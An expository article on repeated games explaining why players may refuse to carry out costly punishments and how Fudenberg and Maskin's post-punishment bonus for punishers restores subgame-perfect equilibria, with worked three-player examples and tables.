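# Rewarding the punishers: how a bonus after punishment makes minmaxing credible in repeated games with communication

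## Why players may refuse to carry out a punishment

In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision many times and can react to what the others did. Firms that set prices every month play such a game, as do farmers who share a pasture. A firm that would undercut its rivals if they competed only once may hold back if it expects a price war in return. Much of the game theory on repeated games is about which forms of cooperation such threats can support.

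A threat deters only if the players who made it would carry it out, and retaliation often hurts them too. If one firm in a cartel cheats, the others can punish it by flooding the market until profits fall to zero, but they lose their own profits as well. If they would rather not retaliate, a firm that foresees this has little to fear from cheating. The standard solution, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published in 1986, is to reward the punishers afterward. Once the punishment ends, play moves to an arrangement in which those who carried it out do better than if they had refused.

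### Payoffs over time and the folk theorem

The players repeat a one-period game called the *stage game*. In the basic model, all players choose their actions simultaneously, and everyone then sees what everyone did. Later payoffs count for less than earlier ones. The *discount factor*, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next period's payoff relative to this period's. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, derives it from impatience and the chance that the game will end. A player who does not mind waiting, but sees a one per cent chance that the game will end after each period, has δ = 0.99.

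A player's *average payoff* is the discounted sum of her payoffs multiplied by (1−δ):

(1−δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …)

where u₁ is her payoff in the first period, u₂ in the second, and so on. The multiplication puts the sum on the scale of a single period, so a player who gets 3 in every period has an average payoff of 3. Her *continuation payoff* is the average she expects from some given point of the game onwards.

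A player's *minmax level* is the lowest payoff the other players can hold her to when she replies as well as she can. To "minmax" her is to choose the actions that do this. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs does not affect her choices, so theorists usually shift each player's payoffs so that everyone's minmax level is 0.

According to the *folk theorem*, sufficiently patient players can sustain every feasible payoff vector that gives each player more than her minmax level. A payoff vector is a list of average payoffs, one per player, and it is feasible if some mixture of the stage game's outcomes produces it. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists of the 1950s believed something like it before anyone had proved it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), written for that year's economics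 prize, credits Aumann with the first precise and general version, in 1959.

Early versions of the folk theorem used *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player gains by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. This condition doesn't require players to be willing to carry out threats that are never triggered when everyone follows their strategies. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* requires that no player gain by departing from her strategy after any history, including histories in which someone has cheated. Players must therefore be willing to punish a cheater, to punish anyone who failed to punish a cheater, and so on without end. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes, how much a player loses by punishing matters for subgame-perfect equilibrium but not for Nash equilibrium.

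### A game in which punishing hurts

Suppose three players each choose, in every period, to help, to idle, or to harm one other player. A player starts each period with 4 and gains 1 for each other player who helps. She loses 1 if she helps, 6 if she harms someone, and 2 for each player who harms her.

A player's best action in any period is to idle, whatever the others do, because helping and harming both lower her own payoff in that period. The other two players hurt her most by both harming her, which leaves her with 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 if she idles. Every player's minmax payoff is therefore 0. Each of the two *punishers*, the players who hold her to that payoff, gets 4 − 6 = −2.

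| What the players do | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All idle | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All help | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Player 1 helps, 2 and 3 idle | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 harm player 1, who idles | 0 | −2 | −2 |

If they play only once, everyone idles, which is the only equilibrium of the stage game. If they play repeatedly, they can easily reach the second row by all helping until somebody fails to, and idling forever after that. A player who stops helping gets 6 once and 4 from then on, which is no better than a steady 5 if δ is at least 1/2. The threat is credible because everyone idling is already an equilibrium of the stage game. James Friedman showed in the 1970s that this kind of reversion can sustain any payoffs that are better for every player than those of a stage-game equilibrium.

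In the third row, player 1 helps in every period, players 2 and 3 idle, and the payoffs are (3, 5, 5). All three payoffs are above 0, so the folk theorem covers this case, and their total of 13 is higher than the 12 the players get when all idle. But the threat of returning to idling cannot keep player 1 helping, because she gets 3 a period by helping and would get 4 a period once everyone idled. Only harm can bring her below 4, and whoever inflicts it loses 6 a period.

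The simplest threat is to minmax player 1 forever if she ever fails to help, with players 2 and 3 harming her in every later period. Cheating then gives her 4 once and 0 afterwards, an average of 4(1−δ). For this to be no more than the 3 she gets by helping, δ only has to be at least 1/4. Players 2 and 3 cannot gain by deviating while she helps, so the three strategies then form a Nash equilibrium.

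Now suppose player 1 cheats anyway. If players 2 and 3 carry out the punishment, they each get −2 in every period from then on. Either of them could instead idle for the rest of the game and be sure of at least 0, even if both other players harmed her in every period, so no penalty for refusing could make −2 forever the better choice. Player 1 can work this out too. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give this as the reason the strategies behind the classical theorem are not, in general, subgame perfect.

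### Punishing for a while and then returning

An endless punishment is far harsher than deterrence requires. Player 1 gains 1 by idling in a period when she should help, and each period of harm lowers her payoff by 3 compared with the agreed path, so a single period deters her if 3δ is at least 1. The punishment phase can therefore last T periods, after which everyone returns to (3, 5, 5). Anyone who refuses to take part becomes the next *deviator*. The other two players harm her for T periods, starting in the next period, and then all three return to the agreed path.

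This looks more reasonable, and player 1 has no cause to resist while she is the victim, because idling is her best reply. The weak point is again with the punishers. At the start of the punishment phase, player 2 can choose between these two streams of payoffs:

- If she complies, she gets −2 for T periods and then 5 for ever.
- If she refuses by idling, she gets 4 now, 0 for the next T periods, and then 5 for ever.

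Her gain from complying, divided by (1−δ), is

−2(1 + δ + … + δ^(T−1)) − 4 + 5δ^T

The first term is what she loses by harming for T periods. The 4 is the payoff she could have received immediately by idling. The last term is all she gains by complying. The agreed path resumes one period sooner, so she receives one extra payoff of 5, T periods from now.

That advantage is never enough. The first term is at most −2, and 5δ^T is less than 5, so the whole expression is below −2 − 4 + 5 = −1 for every δ under 1 and every T. It stays negative even when player 2 is very patient. As δ approaches 1, the expression approaches 1 − 2T, which is −1 for a punishment of one period and −5 for a punishment of three. A longer punishment also lengthens the penalty for refusing, but it makes player 2 less willing to punish, because she loses more in a period spent punishing than in a period spent being punished.

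Player 2 would refuse to start the punishment. If she had already reached the last period of a phase of two or more periods, and were patient, she would complete it, because one more payoff of −2 is better than becoming the victim of a new phase. With T = 2, this holds for δ above about 0.70.

### Longer punishments for those who refuse

If a penalty of T periods is too weak to make player 2 punish someone else for T periods, an obvious remedy is a longer penalty. *Long-Term Competition* (Aumann and Shapley, 1994), in circulation since 1976, and *Equilibrium in supergames with the overtaking criterion* (Rubinstein, 1979) contain versions of this idea. The other players minmax a cheater just long enough to cancel her gain. If one of them refuses, the others punish her long enough to make refusal unprofitable. Anyone who refuses to carry out that punishment faces a longer one, and so on.

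Both works assume that players do not discount. The sum of infinitely many payoffs is usually infinite, so the players need another way to compare streams. Aumann and Shapley use one such criterion, the long-run average. Fudenberg and Maskin explained in a 1991 paper that the problem of reluctant punishers hardly arises under this criterion, because a gain confined to finitely many periods does not affect the average. Player 2's long-run average is 5 whether she harms player 1 for ten periods or idles and takes the consequences, so she has no reason either to refuse or to comply.

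Under Rubinstein's overtaking criterion, finite losses matter. Roughly, a player prefers one stream of payoffs to another if its running total eventually pulls ahead and stays ahead. The ladder of punishments can therefore deter refusal. Suppose player 2 must harm someone for T periods and will suffer T′ periods of harm if she refuses. Over the T′ + 1 periods that pass before both streams are back at 5, compliance gives her a total of −2T + 5(T′ + 1 − T) and refusal gives her 4. She complies if T′ is greater than (7T − 1)/5, so each punishment has to be about 7/5 as long as the one it enforces. Starting from one period for player 1, the lengths run 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 14, 20 and so on. They grow without limit, but each is finite, and without discounting a longer punishment is always worse.

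With discounting this last property disappears. Harming someone for T periods and then receiving 5 for ever has an average value of

−2(1 − δ^T) + 5δ^T = 7δ^T − 2

which is negative once δ^T falls below 2/7. At δ = 0.99 that happens when T reaches 125. A player who faces 125 periods of harming others would do better to idle for the rest of the game and put up with whatever follows, so nobody will carry out a punishment of that length, however severe the penalty for refusing. More patience raises the ceiling, to a little over 1,250 periods at δ = 0.999, but for any δ below 1 there is one. Yet the earlier calculation showed that a penalty of equal length is never enough, whatever the length. Each punishment must last at least one period longer than the one it enforces, and a sequence of whole numbers that rises at every step will pass any ceiling.

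The table gives the shortest punishment that would work at each step of a chain. In this chain, player 1 cheats, player 2 refuses to punish her, player 3 refuses to punish player 2, player 2 refuses to punish player 3, and so on.

| Refusals so far | Periods of punishment, no discounting | Periods of punishment, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 14 | 15 |
| 9 | 40 | 51 |
| 10 | 56 | 83 |
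| 11 | 79 | 160 |
| 12 | 111 | none is long enough |

Discounting makes no visible difference for the first few steps. The punishments then lengthen rapidly, because the extra periods are so far in the future that many are needed to strengthen the threat. The 160-period punishment is above the ceiling, so no one would carry it out. Without that threat, players would not carry out the 83-period punishment either, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier punishment, back to the single period of harm meant for player 1. An eleventh refusal, which nobody expects to see, matters in the first period because subgame perfection requires every threat in the chain to be credible, and each threat here is credible only if the next one is.

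Fudenberg and Maskin make the same point with a two-player game, by asking how patient the players would have to be. Each player chooses C or D. If both choose C they get 1 each, and if both choose D they get −1 each. If only one chooses D, that player gets −2 and the other gets 0. The minmax level is 0, and a player who holds the opponent there gets −2 a period, as in the three-player game. The players aim for an average payoff of ε each, where ε is between 0 and 1, by both choosing C in a fraction (1+ε)/2 of the periods and both choosing D in the rest.

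Suppose a player chooses C when both should choose D. She gets 0 instead of −1, a gain of 1. Punishment then lowers her payoff by ε in each of t₁ periods. To deter her, δε(1 − δ^t₁)/(1−δ) must exceed 1, and no t₁ is large enough unless δ is greater than 1/(1+ε).

The other player now has to choose D for t₁ periods at −2 each. By choosing C instead she would get 1 immediately, followed by t₂ periods at 0. Even if t₂ were endless, she would comply only if

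εδ^t₁ − 3 + 2δ^t₁ + δ > 0

This favours a small t₁, but deterring the original cheater requires a large one, so satisfying both conditions takes a higher δ. The punishment of length t₂ must then be enforced too, which raises the required δ again. Suppose ε = 1/2, so that the players choose C three quarters of the time. Deterring the cheater requires δ above 0.667. Also getting her opponent to punish her requires δ above about 0.922, and the next two steps require about 0.983 and about 0.9965. These bounds converge to 1, so every δ below 1 fails at some step.

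One response is to drop discounting, which many theorists have preferred to do, partly because predictions otherwise depend on all players knowing the exact value of δ. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) calls this "throwing the baby out with the bathwater", since without discounting no single period matters to a player's payoff. It instead keeps discounting and allows only strategies that remain optimal for all sufficiently high values of δ. Fudenberg and Maskin held that real players are not completely patient and that the undiscounted case is useful as an approximation, so on their view a remedy that works only at δ = 1 is of little use.

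These particular strategies fail, but other strategies may still sustain the same payoffs. In two-player games, Fudenberg and Maskin sustain them without a bonus by having both players minmax each other at the same time. They attribute the failure to punishments that hurt the punisher more than the victim. Each threat must then be harsher than the one before, and distant periods cannot add enough harshness. Rasmusen explains that, under discounting, severity does not grow fast enough as the punishment gets longer. With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin fix the length of each player's punishment. Play then moves to payoffs that include a lasting bonus for the punishers, instead of returning to the old path, where player 2 gets 5 whether she harmed player 1 or was harmed herself.

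## The bonus that makes punishing worthwhile

If each refusal to punish calls for a longer punishment than the last, the punishments eventually become too long for discounting players to carry out. Fudenberg and Maskin keep all punishments at the same length, T, and deter refusal by rewarding the punishers. Once a punishment is over, the players who carried it out get more in every later period than they would have got as its target. A punisher who refuses becomes the next target, so she loses this difference for good.

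### The three phases

Suppose the players want to sustain an average payoff v for each player, where v can differ between players but is always above 0. Fudenberg and Maskin choose a second payoff v′ for each player, lower than v but still above 0, and a bonus ρ greater than 0. The strategies in Theorem 2 of their 1986 paper then have three phases:

1. *Agreed path.* The players choose actions that give everyone v, until some player j deviates.
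2. *Punishment phase.* The other players minmax j for T periods.
3. *Reward phase.* From then on, the players choose actions that give j her v′ and every other player her v′ + ρ.

If anyone deviates during the second or third phase, a new punishment phase starts in the next period with her as the target. This rule covers a punisher who refuses to punish as well as a deviator who resists. Players can ignore deviations by two or more players in the same period, because an equilibrium only requires that no player gain by deviating alone. According to the theorem, these strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium for every δ close enough to 1, provided that the game's payoffs allow such a bonus.

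In the three-player game of the previous section, player 1 helps on the agreed path while players 2 and 3 idle, which gives payoffs of (3, 5, 5). To punish player j, the other two harm her for T periods. The reward phase then lasts forever, with only j helping. She gets 3 and each of the others gets 5, so v′ is 3 for every player and ρ is 2. Play returns to the agreed path if player 1 was the target. If player 2 was the target, she takes over from player 1 as the helper, and payoffs become (5, 3, 5).

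For player 2, this differs from the strategies that failed earlier only in what happens if she refuses to harm player 1 as prescribed. She now ends up with 3 a period instead of returning to 5. If she does harm player 1, she still returns to 5 a period.

The bonus therefore need not leave punishers better off than on the agreed path. Players 2 and 3 get 5 both before player 1 cheats and after they have punished her, and in other games v′ + ρ can be lower than v. The requirement, as Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) state it in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, is that each player must get less after her own punishment than after anyone else's. The difference can vary between players. They also correct a minor error in the 1986 proof, which assumes that some feasible v′ lies below v for every player. That can fail if v is on the lower boundary of the feasible set. In the example, player 1's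 v′ equals her v, but a single period at 0 is enough to deter her.

### One punishment for each player

The earlier ladder of punishments needed a different punishment length for each number of refusals. With three players, the new strategies need only four paths of play: the agreed path and one punishment path per player. Each punishment path consists of T periods of harm, then the reward phase. The next path depends only on who deviated last, not on how they deviated or what happened before.

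Fudenberg and Maskin took this feature from the work of Dilip Abreu. In *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, Abreu (1988) proved that if players do not randomise, any path of play produced by a subgame-perfect equilibrium can also be sustained with one fixed punishment path per player. With n players, that makes n + 1 paths, including the original path.

The argument relies on each player having a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium, the one that gives her the lowest payoff. In any equilibrium, the play that would follow a deviation by player 2 from the equilibrium path can be replaced with her worst equilibrium. The original play was also an equilibrium, so it gave her at least as much as the replacement does, and she still has no reason to deviate. The other players are willing to carry out the replacement because it is an equilibrium too. The same replacement works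 for any deviation by player 2, whatever its size or timing.

Manea (2016) explains in *Repeated Games* why a worst equilibrium for player 2 exists. In any sequence of equilibrium paths whose payoffs to player 2 fall towards the lowest equilibrium level, some of the paths get closer and closer to a limiting path, which is also an equilibrium path. The proof assumes that the players' action sets are closed and bounded, that payoffs vary continuously with actions, and that at least one equilibrium without randomisation exists.

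Abreu concludes that, with discounting, there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime". Even a player who could gain in the short run by resisting her own punishment may be deterred if the others restart it.

Abreu's result applies to games in which players move simultaneously within a period. Mailath, Nocke and White (2004), in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, give two examples in which players move in sequence within the period and the result fails. Sustaining certain outcomes in those games requires a response that depends on both who deviated and how.

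Fudenberg and Maskin use punishments that do not depend on history, but they do not need the worst ones. In the example with T = 1, a player who is about to be punished expects an average payoff of 3δ, which is close to 3 if she is patient. This mild punishment can deter her because the gain from cheating for one period is also a very small part of a patient player's average.

Having a fixed punishment for each player also removes the need for an endless chain of different threats. A player who refuses to punish faces the same consequences whether the target cheated or refused to punish someone else. Every punisher in the chain therefore faces the same choice, and a single inequality covers them all.

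### Which deviations could pay

To verify the equilibrium, it is enough to check that no player gains by deviating once and complying from then on. Suppose some longer series of deviations raised a player's payoff. Payoffs in the distant future count for almost nothing, so a finite series would raise it too. The last deviation in that series is a single deviation followed by compliance. If it brings no gain, the player can drop it without loss, then the one before it, and so on until none are left.

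Consider first a player on the agreed path, and let d be the most she can get in the current period by deviating. She then gets 0 for T periods and v′ for ever, which is an average of

(1−δ)d + δ^(T+1)v′

She gets v if she complies. As δ approaches 1 with T fixed, the value of deviating approaches v′, which is lower than v, so a patient player complies.

The target of a punishment complies at every δ. She cannot get more than 0 in the current period, and resisting restarts the T periods, which would only delay v′.

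In the reward phase, the player who has just been the target gets v′ and would come back to v′ after another punishment. The only thing that deters her is the T periods at 0. She complies if

d ≤ v′(1 + δ + … + δ^T)

and T must be long enough to ensure this. The other players get v′ + ρ in the reward phase and would fall permanently to v′, so they comply if they are patient.

That leaves the punishers, whose refusal defeated the earlier strategies.

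### The punisher's condition

Let w be a punisher's payoff in each period of the punishment phase, and now let d be the most she can get in one period by refusing. At the start of the phase, she can expect one of two streams:

- If she complies, she gets w for T periods and v′ + ρ for ever after.
- If she refuses, she gets d now, 0 for T periods as the next target, and v′ for ever after.

In an average payoff the first T periods together have a weight of 1−δ^T, and everything after them has a weight of δ^T. She therefore complies if

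(1−δ^T)w + δ^T(v′+ρ) ≥ (1−δ)d + δ^(T+1)v′

This condition covers the first period of the punishment phase. With s periods at w left before the reward, complying is worth (1−δ^s)w + δ^s(v′+ρ), a weighted average of w and v′ + ρ that moves in only one direction as s falls. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, therefore check only the first and last periods. If w is lower than v′ + ρ, as it is whenever punishing is a sacrifice, complying is worth least in the first period, so a punisher who is willing to comply then is also willing to comply in every later period.

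As δ approaches 1 with T fixed, δ^T and δ^(T+1) both approach 1. The left side of the condition then approaches v′ + ρ and the right side approaches v′. Any positive ρ therefore satisfies the condition if players are sufficiently patient, however unpleasant punishing may be.

The reason is easier to see in total payoffs. Dividing the difference between the two sides by 1−δ gives the punisher's total gain from complying:

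w(1 + δ + … + δ^(T−1)) − d + δ^T v′ + δ^T ρ/(1−δ)

The first term is what she receives while punishing, and the second is the payoff she gives up by not refusing. The third arises because a refuser starts her own T periods, and so reaches the reward phase, one period later. As δ approaches 1, the sum of these three terms approaches Tw − d + v′, which is finite because punishing lasts only T periods. The last term is the total value of the bonus, which grows without limit because the bonus lasts forever. A payoff of 1 in every period is worth 10 in total at δ = 0.9 and 100 at δ = 0.99.

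Longer punishments failed, but a bonus works because it gives the punisher a stronger incentive without making her punish for longer.

Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, show that the argument does not depend on the details of w and d. A patient enough player complies even if punishing gives her the lowest payoff in the game throughout the punishment and refusing gives her the highest payoff in the game until her own punishment begins.

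### The example solved

In the three-player game, a punisher gets w = −2 when she harms the deviator and d = 4 if she idles instead. With T = 1, v′ = 3 and ρ = 2, the condition is

−2(1−δ) + 5δ ≥ 4(1−δ) + 3δ²

Collecting terms gives

3δ² − 11δ + 6 ≤ 0

The left side is zero at δ = 2/3 and at δ = 3, and negative in between, so a punisher complies if δ is at least 2/3. At δ = 2/3, complying and refusing both give her an average of 8/3. At δ = 0.9, complying gives her 4.3 and refusing gives her 2.83.

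The player who helps is less tempted to deviate. As before, one period of harm deters her from idling if δ is at least 1/3. The same condition applies to player 1 on the agreed path and to any player who has to help in the reward phase, since their payoffs are the same. The table shows the four positions a player can be in and the best single deviation from each.

| Position | Payoffs if she complies | Payoffs if she deviates | She complies if |
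|---|---|---|---|
| Helping while the others idle | 3, 3, 3, … | 4, 0, 3, … | δ ≥ 1/3 |
| Idling while someone else helps | 5, 5, 5, … | 4, 0, 3, … | always |
| Being harmed | 0, 3, 3, … | −1, 0, 3, … | always |
| Harming the deviator | −2, 5, 5, … | 4, 0, 3, … | δ ≥ 2/3 |

The strategies are therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is at least 2/3, the lowest value at which players 2 and 3 are willing to punish. If δ is between 1/3 and 2/3, a credible threat of one period of harm would be enough to keep player 1 helping, but these strategies don't make the threat credible because players 2 and 3 would not carry it out.

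The same strategies work at every δ from 2/3 up to, but not including, 1. Each line of the table involves only one player's discount factor, so the players need not share a discount factor or know one another's exactly. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* proves a more general version, using one punishment-and-reward path per player, as Fudenberg and Maskin do, to construct equilibria that hold at all sufficiently high discount factors at once. The result does not cover punishments that require a punisher to randomise between actions with different immediate payoffs.

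A smaller bonus requires more patience. If the punishers got 3 + ρ in the reward phase instead of 5, and everything else stayed the same, their condition would be

3δ² − (9+ρ)δ + 6 ≤ 0

| Bonus ρ | Lowest δ at which a punisher complies |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.785 |
| 0.5 | 0.871 |
| 0.1 | 0.969 |
| 0.01 | 0.997 |
| 0 | none |

For small bonuses, the largest 1−δ that still works is roughly ρ divided by the net loss from punishing, d − Tw − v′, which is 3 in this game. Halving a small bonus therefore means that players can be only about half as impatient. The theorem guarantees that some δ below 1 is high enough, but if the game has room only for a tiny bonus, the required δ may be higher than any that real players have.

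Benoît and Krishna's pessimistic assumptions help show how much the details of punishing matter when the bonus is large. The lowest payoff in this game is −6, for a player who harms someone while both others harm her, and the highest is 6, for a player who idles while both others help. Even if a punisher got −6 by complying and 6 by refusing, she would still comply for a bonus of 2 if δ were about 0.83 or more.

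### The threat and the bonus

If a punisher refuses to punish, the others punish her for T periods. Afterwards she gets v′ instead of v′ + ρ, so she also loses the bonus ρ.

The threat alone is never enough here, as the failure of equal-length punishments in the previous section showed.

To see the effect of the bonus alone, suppose that nobody harms a player who refuses to punish, but that she has to help in every period from the next one on. If she refuses, she gets 4 once and 3 afterwards. If she complies, she gets −2 once and 5 afterwards. By refusing she gains 6 now and loses 2 in every later period, so she complies if 2δ/(1−δ) is at least 6, or δ is at least 3/4. Adding the threat of harm lowers this threshold to 2/3, so the bonus provides most of the punishers' incentive. The threat of harm is still needed for the player who helps, because she gets no bonus and would rather idle for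 4 than help for 3.

In other games the threat is sufficient. Setting ρ to 0 and letting δ approach 1 turns the punisher's condition into

Tw + v′ > d

If w is above 0, some T always satisfies this. A punisher gets w in each period of the punishment, whereas a refuser gets 0 in each period of her own punishment, so lengthening both punishments makes refusal less attractive. If w is 0 or negative, longer punishments do not help, and the threat works only if v′ is large enough to outweigh d and the loss from punishing.

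Suppose that harming someone lowered the punisher's payoff by 1 instead of 6. A punisher would then get 3 a period, only 1 less than by idling. The players could harm a deviator for one period and go back to (3, 5, 5), without any bonus. Players 2 and 3 would take part if δ were at least 1/5, and player 1, who has less to return to, if it were at least 1/3. If the reduction were 3.5, player 1 would get 0.5 a period while punishing, and the punishment phase would have to last at least three periods for her to take part. If it were 4 or more, she would not take part however long the phase lasted.

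The threat can also be enough when punishing is very costly, if all players suffer together. This is how Fudenberg and Maskin handle two-player games. Each player minmaxes the other, so a player who refuses gets at most 0 in that period, and her refusal restarts the punishment. She complies as long as the punishment and the return to the agreed path are together worth more than 0 to her.

With three players, it may be impossible to minmax everyone at once. In the example, holding one player to 0 requires both of the others to harm that player, but each player can harm only one other. The harshest equal treatment is a ring, in which player 1 harms player 2, player 2 harms player 3 and player 3 harms player 1. Each then gets 4 − 6 − 2 = −4, but a player who idles instead gets 2.

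Suppose that the players respond to any deviation with one period of this ring and then return to (3, 5, 5), and that a refusal makes them repeat it. A player who refuses gets 2 now and faces the same prospect a period later, so she complies only if that prospect has an average value of at least 2. For player 1 this means

−4(1−δ) + 3δ ≥ 2

which requires δ to be at least 6/7. For players 2 and 3, 2/3 is enough. The ring therefore sustains (3, 5, 5) without a bonus, though it demands more patience than the bonus does. It works only because every player's agreed payoff is above the 2 that she can secure for herself while the ring lasts. If the agreed path gave some player between 0 and 2, she would refuse to take part in the ring at any δ. A bonus can sustain such payoffs too, because the others can then hold each deviator to 0 one at a time.

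## How long punishment and reward should last

In the three-player game, one period of harm is enough to deter cheating. Other games need longer punishments, and each extra period adds to the punishers' losses. The punishment length T therefore has a lower limit, which depends on how much a deviator can gain, and an upper limit, which depends on how much the punishers can recover afterward.

### Limits on the length of punishment

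Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 proof sets the lower limit with a simple rule. Let M be the greatest payoff that a player can get in any single period. Then T must satisfy

M/v′ < 1 + T

This is the previous section's condition for deterring a player who has just been punished, d ≤ v′(1 + δ + … + δ^T), with M in place of d and δ close to 1.

The rule is sufficient but stricter than necessary. In the three-player game, M is 6, the payoff of a player who idles while both others help, and v′ is 3, so the rule requires at least two periods. But on the paths these strategies use, only one player helps at a time, and she can get no more than 4 by idling, so one period is enough to deter her.

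If v′ is close to 0, the punishment has to be long, because a player held to 0 loses only v′ each period. With M = 6 and v′ = 0.1, T must be at least 60. A punisher who gets −2 a period would then have a total payoff of −120 or lower before her reward began.

The upper limit follows from the punisher's condition in the previous section, solved for the bonus:

ρ ≥ [(1−δ)d − (1−δ^T)w − δ^T(1−δ)v′] / δ^T

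As before, d is what a punisher can get in one period by refusing to punish, and w is what she gets in each period of punishing. The table gives the smallest adequate bonus for the three-player game, where d = 4, w = −2 and v′ = 3.

| Periods of punishment T | Smallest bonus at δ = 0.9 | Smallest bonus at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1.76 | 0.12 |
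| 10 | 4.58 | 0.23 |

The reward phase in this game provides a bonus of 2, which at δ = 0.9 is enough to sustain five periods of punishment but not six. Ten periods would require a bonus more than twice as large. The required bonus rises faster than T because a longer punishment adds to the punisher's losses and also postpones her reward. When players are more patient, the same bonus can sustain much longer punishments, up to 67 periods at δ = 0.99 and 691 at δ = 0.999.

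A longer punishment requires more patient players. With a bonus of 2, the lowest δ at which punishers comply rises from 0.667 at T = 1 to about 0.785 at T = 2 and about 0.94 at T = 10. One period already deters the player who helps, so there is no reason to add a second in this game.

Players can sometimes make a punishment harsher instead of longer. Firms that choose how much to produce can flood the market for one period, at a heavy loss to all, and then go back to colluding. Economists call this a stick-and-carrot punishment. In *On Globally Optimal Punishments in the Repeated Cournot Game*, Delbono and Lambertini study firms that compete in quantities and face linear demand. They find that one period of punishment can be optimal for large cartels, but small cartels may need two to reach the harshest credible punishment.

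### Punishments that lengthen with patience

In the 1986 proof, the punishment length T stays fixed while δ rises towards 1, so the punishment makes up a shrinking share of a player's average payoff. A five-period punishment has a weight of 41 per cent at δ = 0.9 but 0.5 per cent at δ = 0.999. This makes the threat smaller, but the gain from cheating once also shrinks.

Fudenberg and Maskin's 1991 paper needed a threat that does not shrink as players become more patient. The earlier proof had let the players coordinate on a random draw that everyone could see, such as a coin toss, which made each player's expected payoff the same in every period. In the 1991 paper, the players instead follow a fixed sequence of outcomes with the right average, and some stretches of the sequence are worse for a player than others. Her average payoff from a given period onwards may therefore be below her target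 by up to a small amount ε. If T is fixed, punishing a sufficiently patient player with T periods at 0 lowers her average payoff by less than ε, so the threat may not deter her from deviating during a bad stretch.

The length of the punishment, N(δ), therefore depends on δ. It is the smallest whole number N that satisfies three conditions for every player, which the paper numbers (2) to (4):

(2) (1−δ)M + δ^(N+1)v′ < v′ − ε

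(3) (1−δ)M + δ^(N+1)v′ < (1−δ^N)w + δ^N(v′+ρ)

(4) (1−δ)M + δ^(N+1)v′ < (1−δ)w + δ(v′+ρ)

The left side of each condition is the same, and is the most that a player can get by deviating once. Condition (2) prevents cheating on the agreed path and in the reward phase, where a player who complies can always expect at least v′ − ε. Condition (3) prevents a punisher from refusing to punish in the first period of the punishment, and condition (4) does the same for the last period.

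As δ rises, N(δ) rises with it in such a way that δ^N(δ) stays near a constant x between 0 and 1. The punishment then keeps a roughly constant weight of 1 − x, however patient the players are. Letting δ approach 1 turns conditions (2) and (3) into

xv′ < v′ − ε  and  xv′ < (1−x)w + x(v′+ρ)

The first sets an upper bound on x, so the punishment can't be too short, and the second sets a lower bound, so it can't be too long. Condition (4) holds automatically in the limit. With the payoffs of the three-player game and ε = 0.3, x must be between 0.5 and 0.9. Since N(δ) is the smallest number that works, x ends up at the top of this range. N(δ) is 3 at δ = 0.9, 12 at δ = 0.99 and 107 at δ = 0.999.

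Neither version holds a deviator to her minmax level overall, because she gets v′ afterwards. A longer punishment brings her closer to that level, but a punishment must last a whole number of periods. Ray (2006), in lecture notes titled *Repeated Games*, gives an example with two players who can each guarantee themselves 1. They normally get 2 each, and after any deviation they both get 0 for two periods before returning to 2. At δ = 0.707 this punishment is worth exactly 1 to each player. At a slightly higher δ it is worth a little more, but adding a third period at 0 would bring it below 1, so the players would not go through with it.

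A punishment of random length avoids this problem. In *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990), the deviator has to choose an action that hurts her while the others minmax her. After each period, a public random draw decides whether the punishment ends, with the probability of ending set so that her expected average payoff is exactly 0.

In the three-player game, the target could be made to help while the others harm her, which gives her −1 a period and raises each punisher's payoff from −2 to −1. If the punishment ends with probability (1−δ)/(3δ) after each period, her later payoffs of 3 a period exactly offset her losses. At δ = 0.9 the probability is 1 in 27, so the punishment lasts 27 periods on average. The punishers expect an average of 0.5 each, because they will get 5 a period once the punishment ends. A punisher who refused would get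 5 once and then an average of 0 as the next target, so punishers comply if δ is at least 0.9.

This threat is as strong as minmaxing the deviator forever, which the punishers would not carry out. It requires more patience than one period of harm, which works once δ reaches 0.667. The conditions are also stricter than in 1986, because it must be possible to give all players less than their minmax levels at once and to reward a punisher many times more than the deviator.

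### Whether the reward can end

So far the bonus has lasted forever. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) instead uses a reward phase that lasts a fixed number of periods, R, after which the players return to the original path.

How large R must be depends on T. The following calculation for the three-player game does not come from a published paper. Suppose the others harm a deviator for T periods, she then helps alone for R periods, and player 1 then becomes the helper again. For δ close to 1, it is enough to compare total payoffs over the T + R + 1 periods before a player who refused to punish returns to the original path.

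Players 2 and 3 get 5 on the original path. If one of them complies, she gets −2 for T periods and 5 in each of the other R + 1 periods, for a total of −2T + 5(R + 1). If she refuses, she gets 4 once, 0 for T periods and 3 for R periods, for a total of 4 + 3R. She prefers to comply if R > T − 1/2, which for whole numbers means R ≥ T.

Player 1 gets only 3 on the original path. If she helps to punish one of the others, she gets −2 for T periods, 5 for R periods and 3 in the remaining period, a total of −2T + 5R + 3. If she refuses, she gets 4 + 3R. She complies if R is greater than T + 1/2, so she needs R ≥ T + 1. The reward has to last one period longer for her because complying brings her back sooner to a path she likes less.

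More generally, the total bonus ρR must exceed d − Tw − v, where v is the punisher's payoff on the original path. A temporary reward can therefore work without getting longer as δ approaches 1. But it requires more patience than a permanent reward, as the table shows for T = 1.

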